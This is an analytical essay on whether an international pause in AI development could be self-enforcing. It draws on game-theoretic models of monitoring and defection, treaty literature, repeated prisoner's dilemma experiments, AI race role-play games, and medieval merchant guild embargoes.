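Gan gives each country the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

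| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with numbers Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much governments value control of AI relative to survival.

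Monitoring changes the game because it may expose a cheat in time. Suppose it would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that the cheat escapes notice throughout the window is e^(−mw). An undetected cheat gets 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both race, so the cheat gets 1.0. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

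1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. So small a chance is enough because a cheat that fails loses most of the benefit of the pause.

The second bound comes from the cost. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, and it will join only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race:

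2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0,

so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if 0.383/*w* is no more than 0.0556, and therefore only if the window is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
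| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than either country gains from the pause, so both would rather race.

At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, a country that did cheat would still have a 68% chance of escaping notice. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. That much monitoring would take 5.2 from each country's payoff, while the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The agreement therefore relies on each government making the same calculation as Gan, and it offers little protection against one that miscalculates or values control more highly.

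Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so the first-round problem is still there. With the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by pausing or cheating, and any doubt makes cheating better. More monitoring makes it safer to comply but more expensive to join. Under these payoffs, the best compromise at the start is about 0.0375 findings a month, and even then a country should join and pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 72% likely to comply. The rival's willingness to pay for monitoring is some reassurance, since a country that expected a race wouldn't pay, but a country that expected to cheat successfully would.

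### What moves the date

Month 18.9 is a product of the chosen inputs, and Gan's variations show how far it can move.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The wronged country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The wronged country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
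| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects and is hard to predict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. If developers learn to spread a training run over many sites, inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centers too. Gan's figure covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections might expose, which are a common reason for states to refuse inspections.

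Treaty drafters could make a mistake by setting a single deadline for detecting cheating. A system that detects any cheating within a year is just fast enough on the first day of Gan's pause. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, the inspectors have met the one-year deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the cheating.

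Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause carries a 1.6% risk of catastrophe if the follower does as much safety research as the leader, instead of 2.3%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the actual window reaches that length at month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety work, but the agreement still lasts longer than in the original example if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

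#### Rivals of nearly equal strength

A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research instead of diffusion, so it doesn't slow down as it approaches. Even if it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. This is shorter than the critical window, so the pause cannot begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and an agreement would be possible for a while.

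The follower in the main example is very weak on its own: its research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If China has a ninth of the American AI computing power, as Parrack estimates, and uses it as productively, its own research would run at about a third of the American speed. In Gan's two cases closest to that speed, the pause can hold only until month 8.0 when the follower's research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and until month 2.5 when it runs at 42%.

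If the two countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance immediately puts whichever country cheats ahead. The pause can then hold only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive, but that the pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months.

Unequal prospects also change the date. When the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by pausing and more by cheating, and the date moves from 18.9 to 10.8. Gan treats the size of the lead and the odds in a race as separate inputs. In reality, a larger lead would probably improve the leader's odds, so it would allow more time to respond but also make the follower more discontented.

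#### Assumptions about the breakout

The model treats being overtaken as decisive, which is debatable even on its own figures. If the follower cheats on the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower moves ahead but has nobody to learn from, so it advances at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting harm.

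The secret program can also use all of the follower's computing power, which keeps growing. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would put most chips in monitored facilities, so a state that cheated would have to rely on chips it had hidden. Limiting new chips would make the window shrink more slowly, and protecting secrets better would make it longer from the start. Gan estimates that halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time.

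### When the threat to restart fails

Monitoring deters cheating only if the wronged country would respond to a violation it detected. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, with everything else unchanged, waiting would be better. The wronged country would then not restart development, and a rival that knew this could cheat openly.

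The simulated risks are well above that level. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the outset. At that risk, the game is chicken: each side most wants to advance while the other holds back, and monitoring cannot deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the response window has become too short. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the pause is self-enforcing only for the 4.3 months in between.

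A safer technology doesn't solve the problem. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But the countries have less to gain from a pause, so they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Shared danger therefore gives both countries a reason to want an agreement, but it can also remove the threat that would enforce it. During the first six months of Gan's riskier pause, the parties would need some other deterrent, such as sabotage or shutdown keys. They might also do more safety research before the pause begins.

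#### Punishments that hurt the punisher

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses treaties over shared resources. In one of its two models, a treaty must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a breach, the injured countries must prefer punishing the cheat to forgiving it and resuming cooperation at once.

A threat to punish cheating can become less credible as the number of countries grows. Suppose each country can cut its pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If one country cheats, the others stop cutting until it has made a cut alone. Each of the others gets 1 while it does so, but would get *n* − 3 if all *n* countries went straight back to cooperating. With four countries the two payoffs are equal, so the threat is just credible. With ten, each punisher would get 1 instead of 7, so the cheat can expect forgiveness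 unless the treaty has only a few members do the punishing.

In both of Barrett's models, treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource. A pause between two leading AI powers avoids this difficulty if no third country can catch up. But Gan's riskier scenario shows that even with only two parties, carrying out a punishment can harm the punisher too much to be worthwhile. Gan also cites Barrett's 2003 book, *Environment and Statecraft*, for the argument that treaties work when their terms make countries want to join and comply. Matched safety research is such a term, since it makes the pause worth more to both sides.

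### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which the laggard gives up its research and the leader shares some of its older discoveries.

Each discovery brings everyday benefits, may cause an accident that harms both countries, and has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, they race from then on. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

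When everyday benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race even without a pact. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather not share. If losing the race would do less harm, the pact fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to agree to share.

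Sharing knowledge with the laggard can work better than paying it money. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and returns to the race before that point. The leader therefore has reason to stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat until the agreement fails on its first day. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

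The pact can survive some secrecy. For some parameter values in the model, a laggard has no reason to do hidden research, because it would spend resources on discoveries that the leader will soon share, and an accident might expose the research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

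Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within about a decade, which gave them bargaining power. The precedent is mixed, since some studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

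A more basic limitation of the pact for AI is that only the laggard holds back. The leader continues towards transformative AI, with whatever danger that involves, and the laggard must accept that its rival will get there first. A government that sees a rival's dominance as a threat to its survival would need far more than second-hand technology to agree to this.

### Which agreement gives the first defector least

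Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two agreements based on AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor. In the first, the chips provide proof of how they have been used, and governments respond to violations themselves. In the second, the chips automatically block uses that break the rules, and no country can change the rules alone.

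Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing at 0, the same as a catastrophe. A country keeps the agreement if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also say that defection never pays once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. If winning is worth 10, the threshold is 10% under their rule but 90% under the inequality.

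Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably give the first defector a smaller advantage than one enforced by chips. Chips that enforce the rules keep a government from abandoning the agreement overnight, but a country that secretly found a way around the locks would have a large advantage, since its rival would still be bound by them and might need a long time to remove them. Gan's results support this view, because a two-month delay in restarting ends the pause eight months earlier.

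If both countries are free to restart quickly, then after a breach they could immediately turn all their chips to work the agreement had forbidden, and the race might be more dangerous than if there had been no pause. Enforced rules would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, though Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible at present.

The same inequality applies to the decision to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning, for whom victory is worth 1.5, would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. The laggard could offer the leader concessions to make cooperation worth more.

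Because losing is as bad as catastrophe in this model, a country whose rival breaks the pause has nothing to lose by racing, so its threat to do so is always credible. The countries in Gan's model still value survival under a rival's control, so they may prefer to wait. Governments that fear domination most would find it easier to make the threat believable but harder to risk pausing first.

### How a planned end affects compliance before it

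A known last round can undo cooperation, as in the chain-store example, but a scheduled restart also limits what a cheater can gain. If the follower starts cheating four months before the pause ends and needs five months to catch up, the leader resumes before the follower catches up, even if it detected nothing. In Gan's model of a 36-month pause, this protection begins at month 31.8. Monitoring stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, so neither protects the pause for the roughly 13 months in between.

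A shorter pause would close this gap. At month 18.9 the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, so a pause of about 26 months would end before a later breakout could succeed. It would also bring much of the benefit if the danger ends when the first country completes its program safely. In that case, a 24-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% in Gan's simulation. If the follower's program remains dangerous after the first country finishes, the risk is still 79%.

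By the same reasoning, a five-year pause like the one in Plan A would be exposed for more than three years. The comparison is rough, because Gan's example starts the pause earlier in AI development, and Plan A's inspections might be cheaper or its chip controls tighter.

Finke also points out that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who are confident that the governments won't renew it can spend the remaining time preparing to speed up. They could buy chips, collect data and plan training runs without breaking a limit on training, and each country would have to prepare because the other might. The signatories could extend the limits to cover preparation, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce. The date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

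The parties could instead agree to end the pause when a condition is met, such as experts agreeing that AI systems are safe enough. They would then not know in advance which round was the last. But companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of the condition whether or not the danger had passed, and a country that benefited from the pause might try to prolong it. None of the eight arms-control and environmental arrangements that Finke surveyed specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty.

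Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries can't agree on the conditions by the end, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. The possibility of renewal gives each country something to lose by cheating in the fifth year, but only if it believes the others want to renew.

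## Laboratory experiments on cooperation between strangers

Theory alone can't predict whether rivals will race or hold back when both are equilibria. Since the 1970s, economists have studied that choice by having strangers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money.

In a typical experiment, two anonymous people at computers each choose to cooperate or defect. After every round, a random draw decides whether they play another, so nobody knows which round will be the last. A 3/4 chance of another round acts as a discount factor of 0.75. The series of rounds with one partner is called a match, and when it ends, each player moves on to a new partner. The first round of the first match is the closest laboratory equivalent of the first-round problem.

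### First moves with an unknown partner

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one version of the game, players got 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. In the other, they got 75 and 45. In both versions, if only one player defected, the defector got 100 points and the cooperator got 10. Every 200 points were worth a dollar.

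In half the sessions, a four-sided die determined whether a match continued, and the chance of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, players knew from the start that a match would last one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those chances produce. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round. It excludes the first three matches of each kind, when players were still learning the game.

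| Average length of a match | The die decides when it ends | Players know when it will end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 31% | 13% |
| 4 rounds | 46% | 35% |

People cooperated more in matches with no known end than in fixed-length matches of the same average length. By strict backward reasoning, nobody should cooperate in any round of a four-round match, but about a third of players did in the first round and 11% did in the last. Compliance with a pause that has a fixed end date could similarly start out good and fall to very little towards the end.

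When the chance of another round was 1/2, a cooperative equilibrium existed in the 75-point version but not in the 65-point version. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first and 3% in the second. Having a cooperative equilibrium increased cooperation, but most pairs still failed to reach it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette examined this failure in their 2011 experiment with 266 undergraduates at New York University. Each player got 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version of the game, and the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4. Each person played between 23 and 77 matches under one of the six combinations. The belief thresholds in the table come from comparing the permanent trigger strategy with defecting in every round, as in the earlier examples.

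| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Belief threshold | Cooperated in round one of the first match | Cooperated in round one, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No belief is high enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Over all matches, cooperation rose almost steadily as the threshold fell. The relation was much weaker in the first match, where only 37% of players cooperated when the threshold was 27%, but 54% did when it was 72%. A third of players cooperated even when no belief about their partner could have justified it.

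The share of players who cooperate at the start, compared with the threshold, predicts fairly well how cooperation will change. Cooperation declined in the three treatments where that share was too low to make cooperation worthwhile, and grew in two of the other three. In the remaining treatment, where the threshold was 38%, cooperation started at 57% and averaged 39% over all matches.

Players seem to have learned from their earlier partners. A player whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open the next match by cooperating, depending on the treatment. If too few players cooperate, those who do will keep meeting defectors and stop cooperating. Two AI companies or governments can't learn this way, because they don't face a series of similar rivals.

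### Whether the belief threshold predicts cooperation

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018, pools a larger body of data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. The table divides these data in two ways, first by whether a cooperative equilibrium exists and then by whether the belief threshold is above one half.

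| Condition | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperative equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperative equilibrium exists | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Threshold above one half, or no equilibrium | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Threshold of one half or less | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The threshold predicts cooperation better than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does, although the averages differ only modestly. The clearest evidence comes from games that have a cooperative equilibrium but a threshold above one half. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated in these games about as rarely as in a single-round game. In the 2011 experiment, about 22% of experienced players opened by cooperating in such games, compared with 71% when the threshold was below one half and 6% when no cooperative equilibrium existed.

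The threshold also helps to explain differences among the easier games. When it is below one half, a threshold 10 percentage points lower is associated with about 9 percentage points more cooperation in the seventh match and 11 in the fifteenth. Above one half, its effect is weaker, and by the fifteenth match it is hard to distinguish from zero.

The two measures differ because the condition for an equilibrium assumes that the other side is following the trigger strategy, and so leaves out the sucker's payoff, which is what a cooperator gets if the other side defects. People in the laboratory do take that payoff into account. In one treatment with 20 subjects, the loss from being betrayed was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. The chance of another round was 3/4, well above the minimum of 1/2 for a cooperative equilibrium, but the belief threshold was 80% and very few people cooperated.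 In another treatment, with a threshold of 5%, 86% cooperated.

A low threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the 2011 experiment, players in three of the nine sessions with thresholds below one half cooperated less in the last match than in the first. The survey also compares the threshold with a related measure, based on how far the chance of another round exceeds the level at which the threshold would be one half. The two are too closely correlated in existing experiments to show which better predicts cooperation. Papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote supply 73% of the survey's subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

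#### What experience changes

People who have never played before respond only weakly to how long the game is likely to last. The survey estimates how first-round cooperation would change if the chance of another round rose from about 10% to 90%, using the payoffs from a 1978 experiment. Cooperation would rise from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

In the first experiments, each person played a single match, and researchers concluded that repetition had little effect on cooperation. Later experiments found large effects because they let people play many matches. The older, more discouraging result may be the better guide for rivals about to make their first agreement.

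Players are also more likely to cooperate after a long match, even though their next partner is usually a different person. A player whose last match ran for 15 rounds is about 6 percentage points more likely to open the next one by cooperating than a player whose last match ran for five. Most players could correctly estimate the average length of a match when Dal Bó asked them, so misunderstanding the rules explains at most part of this difference. Some may have needed to experience a long match to appreciate the value of cooperation.

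### When players can't be sure what the other did

The players in these experiments saw exactly what their partners had done, which AI developers seldom will. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied 384 subjects at Harvard in a repeated game with a 7/8 chance of another round. A player who cooperated gave up 2 units, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8. In most treatments, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. Players learned of their own errors, but they saw only their partner's final move and had to guess what the partner had intended.

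| Benefit to the partner | Chance of an error | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% |
| 8 | None | 83% | 78% |

These figures come from the last four matches, when players had some experience. A cooperative equilibrium exists in every treatment except the first. The belief threshold predicted cooperation less well here than in games without errors. Calculated using tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, the threshold is below one half only when the benefit is 5 or 8. It therefore predicted a large increase in cooperation between benefits of 4 and 5, but the largest increase came between 3 and 4.

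Players adapted to the errors by becoming slower to punish. In treatments with a one-in-eight error rate and a cooperative equilibrium, players kept cooperating about two thirds of the time after a partner first appeared to defect, compared with 42% of the time without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. In treatments with a cooperative equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate against a first defection, and many were also forgiving, meaning they resumed cooperating after a punishment. When the benefit was only 3, players who always defected did best.

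FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, and that attempt succeeded.

Leniency helps when players make errors. If two players both intend to cooperate but each has an independent one-in-eight chance of an error in each round, at least one of them will appear to defect in 1 − (7/8)² of rounds, or about 23%. A rule that ends cooperation for good after the first apparent defection would therefore probably end it within a few rounds.

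| Rule for ending cooperation | Average number of rounds before errors alone end it |
|---|---|
| After any round with a defection | 4 |
| After two such rounds in a row | 22 |
| After three such rounds in a row | 100 |

Punishing every apparent breach would quickly destroy an agreement that both sides were trying to keep. The permanent trigger strategy is convenient in theory because it deters so strongly, but it is the least suited to situations where an inspector can misread a data center's power use or a company can exceed a limit by accident.

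But a cheat can exploit leniency. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. A partner who defects every other round is never punished, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that this does better against tit-for-two-tats than cooperating does. Waiting for a second sign of defection also has the same effect as a longer detection lag, and when racing was not very dangerous, the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model could tolerate only a short lag.

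Rivals could respond to an unclear sign of a violation with questions and an inspection, and to repeated or unmistakable signs by ending their own restraint. They would have to act at once on anything that could become a decisive breakout. Better monitoring would make it easier to choose between these responses. The 2011 paper describes an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette in which cooperation increased with the quality of the public signal about what players had done.

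Enforcement is harder when people change partners. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which the chance of another round was 0.9. Cooperation reached 55% between fixed partners but only 6% when players changed partners after every round. But Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, studied groups of strangers who interact indefinitely and found that cooperation could survive even in anonymous settings, and that some forms of monitoring and punishment significantly increased it. Their subjects were mostly selective about whom they punished. In a pact among several AI companies, that would mean acting against the company that broke the rules while still holding the others to them.

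### Smaller stakes and a chance to talk

Reducing all the stakes of a game by the same proportion may do little to encourage cooperation in the first round, even though small first steps are meant to make the opening move less frightening. In the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that multiplying all the payoffs by a common factor had no significant effect on first-round cooperation. The sums were small in every experiment, so this evidence covers a narrow range of stakes. The finding agrees with theory, in which the belief threshold depends on the ratios between payoffs.

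A small first step should therefore help only if later steps are larger. In the 2011 treatment with a 3/4 chance of another round and a reward of 32, for example, the threshold is 81%. It would fall to 35% if the first-round payoffs were halved and later payoffs stayed the same, and to 16% if the first-round payoffs were a quarter of their normal size.

These lower thresholds assume that an untrustworthy partner defects at once. If the partner waits for the first full-sized round, the threshold is still 81%. This is the difficulty raised earlier about choosing the size of a first step. The shortfall in cooperation that Yoder and Haynes found in the laboratory is another reason for caution.

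Talking first can help when both sides want the same outcome. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a 2000 experiment by Gary Charness in which one player in a stag hunt could send the other a message before they chose, and players settled on the better outcome. A promise to cooperate would be less convincing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where the sender does best to break it.

Payments may lead to cooperation where messages do not. Dal Bó and Fréchette also cite an experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin (2007) in which players in a prisoner's dilemma could pay each other and often reached mutual cooperation.

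People may also ignore a coordination aid if nobody has given them a reason to use it. In the 2005 experiment, a screen at the front of the room showed a new random number every ten seconds, which players could use to coordinate their choices, for example by taking turns. Dal Bó's observations and conversations with players suggested that they paid no attention to it, so it never became a focal point.

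### Role-play exercises about AI competition

Role-play exercises come closer to the circumstances of AI companies and governments, but they provide much weaker evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard format, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome.

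The company teams usually raced. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams tended to divide into national blocs, and a losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. In many games, teams also stole each other's model weights and research secrets.

Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. This resembles the first-round problem, but a state may also need to control its own companies before it can promise anything to a rival.

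Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to believe that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies. Such a guarantee would lower the belief threshold by making defeat less terrible, but the winner would have to honor the guarantee after gaining the power to break it.

These findings can't show how often real agreements would fail. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and reported their impressions. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had also discussed the games with each other, so their recollections are not independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The exercise had no comparison group, such as one in which teams could inspect each other's work, so it can't show what would have made agreements more successful.

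The players were also unusual. Most games included people who worked in AI or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed about AI risks. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so players may expect a dramatic crisis and produce one. Those who already worry about AI may also be more willing to cooperate than real leaders would be. The exercises are more useful for finding ways an agreement could break down, such as theft of secrets or hidden research, than for estimating how likely each one is.

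### From students to companies and governments

The repeated-game experiments have better controls, but they leave out much of the danger in an AI agreement. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner in the 2011 experiment gained between 1 and 11 cents in that round. In the experiment with errors, players began with a cushion of 50 units, and nobody fell below 19. A betrayed player lost a little money and soon had a new partner, but a government that held back while its rival achieved a decisive breakout might not get another chance.

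Irreversible loss is likely to make cooperation rarer than these experiments suggest. The result from the treatment in which the loss from betrayal was eight times the gain from cooperation is consistent with this, although even there the loss was only money.

Forecasts about a first agreement should also give little weight to the high rates of cooperation among experienced players. In the 2011 experiment, first-match cooperation rates ranged from 34% to 57%. If two rivals chose independently at those rates, both would cooperate in the first round only 12% to 32% of the time. Lenient players who survived a bad start might recover from it, since many players in the noisy experiment gave a partner another chance.

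In other respects, real rivals have advantages over the students. The students were anonymous and, in most of these experiments, could not talk, inspect each other's work or change the payoffs. In the experiment with errors, they took an average of only 1.3 seconds per move. Governments can negotiate for months and design an agreement that lowers the threshold before anyone has to act. They can exchange hostages or make the opening moves simultaneous.

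AI developers also face uncertainty that the experimenters removed. The students knew the payoffs and the exact chance of another round, and those in the noisy game knew the error rate. Two developers may disagree about all of these, and each may misjudge what the other believes.

It is uncertain whether organisations would cooperate more or less than individuals. A company or ministry can study a rival carefully and correct one person's rash judgment, but it can also contain factions with different goals, and a new leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators found that American elections disrupted long-term strategy and that a transfer of power could undo earlier AI policy. A rival deciding whether to hold back would then need to predict how both the current government and the next would behave.

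## How merchants and cartels enforced agreements without courts

Some medieval merchants and some price-fixing cartels kept agreements going for decades without a court they could rely on. They had much more at stake than the students in these experiments, who risked a few cents at a time. Merchants risked their cargoes, and sometimes their lives, in foreign ports where the only court might belong to the ruler who had wronged them. Firms that fix prices risk large profits and cannot sue a member that undercuts the others.

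### Merchant guilds and the threat to stay away

A medieval ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants. Once they arrived, he could save money by not protecting them, or take their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds, associations of traders from one town or group of towns, made such promises believable by threatening to withdraw all their members' trade. Greif models the argument as a series of games in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

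In the model, the value of trade grows with the number of merchants until it peaks, and near the peak one more merchant adds almost nothing. Suppose the peak is at 1,000 merchants, whose trade is worth 100 a year. The city takes 10 in taxes and spends 5 on protecting them. If only a share *s* of the merchants come, trade is worth 100 × (2*s* − *s*²), and taxes and protection costs shrink in proportion. At a discount factor of 0.8, losing a yearly income from next year onwards costs the city four times that income. The table shows what the city gains and loses if it stops protecting one merchant.

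| Who stays away for good | What the city saves | What the city loses |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| The victim and nine friends | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 0.005 | 20 |

One merchant's threat to stay away does not restrain the ruler, because the city loses little without that merchant's trade. Word of mouth doesn't help enough either if the number of merchants who hear of an abuse grows only in proportion to the number of victims. The threat of a full embargo does deter the city, because it would lose its income from all the merchants, while abusing every one of them would save it only 5.

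An embargo still gives merchants a reason to break it. When most merchants stay away, the city has much more to lose by mistreating any who come, so it can privately make them a believable promise of protection. In this example, the city could credibly promise protection to up to 857 merchants individually during an embargo, and their trade would be worth 98% as much as that of all 1,000. The city would then lose only about 0.4 from the embargo, less than the 0.5 it would save by abusing a tenth of the merchants, so it would go ahead with the abuse.

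A guild had to stop its own members from trading during an embargo. Many guilds held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who disobeyed could lose those rights. A Flemish rule of 1240 barred offenders from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants, and fined anyone who ignored the ban. Guilds also needed someone to decide what counted as a breach. When merchants from five towns agreed in 1261 to boycott dishonest English wool sellers, they appointed one man in each town to judge complaints.

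A company or government that broke an AI agreement could likewise withstand losing one small supplier or customer. If most of its suppliers boycotted it, the rest would have more to gain by continuing to sell to it.

### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants won trading privileges in the Flemish city of Bruges in 1252 and set up a Kontor, a self-governing office run by six elected aldermen. The city violated those privileges, and in 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. Bruges agreed to new terms after two years. It then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. Greif argues that the Kontor controlled only the Germans who were in Bruges at the time, so it could not stop other German merchants from coming during an embargo.

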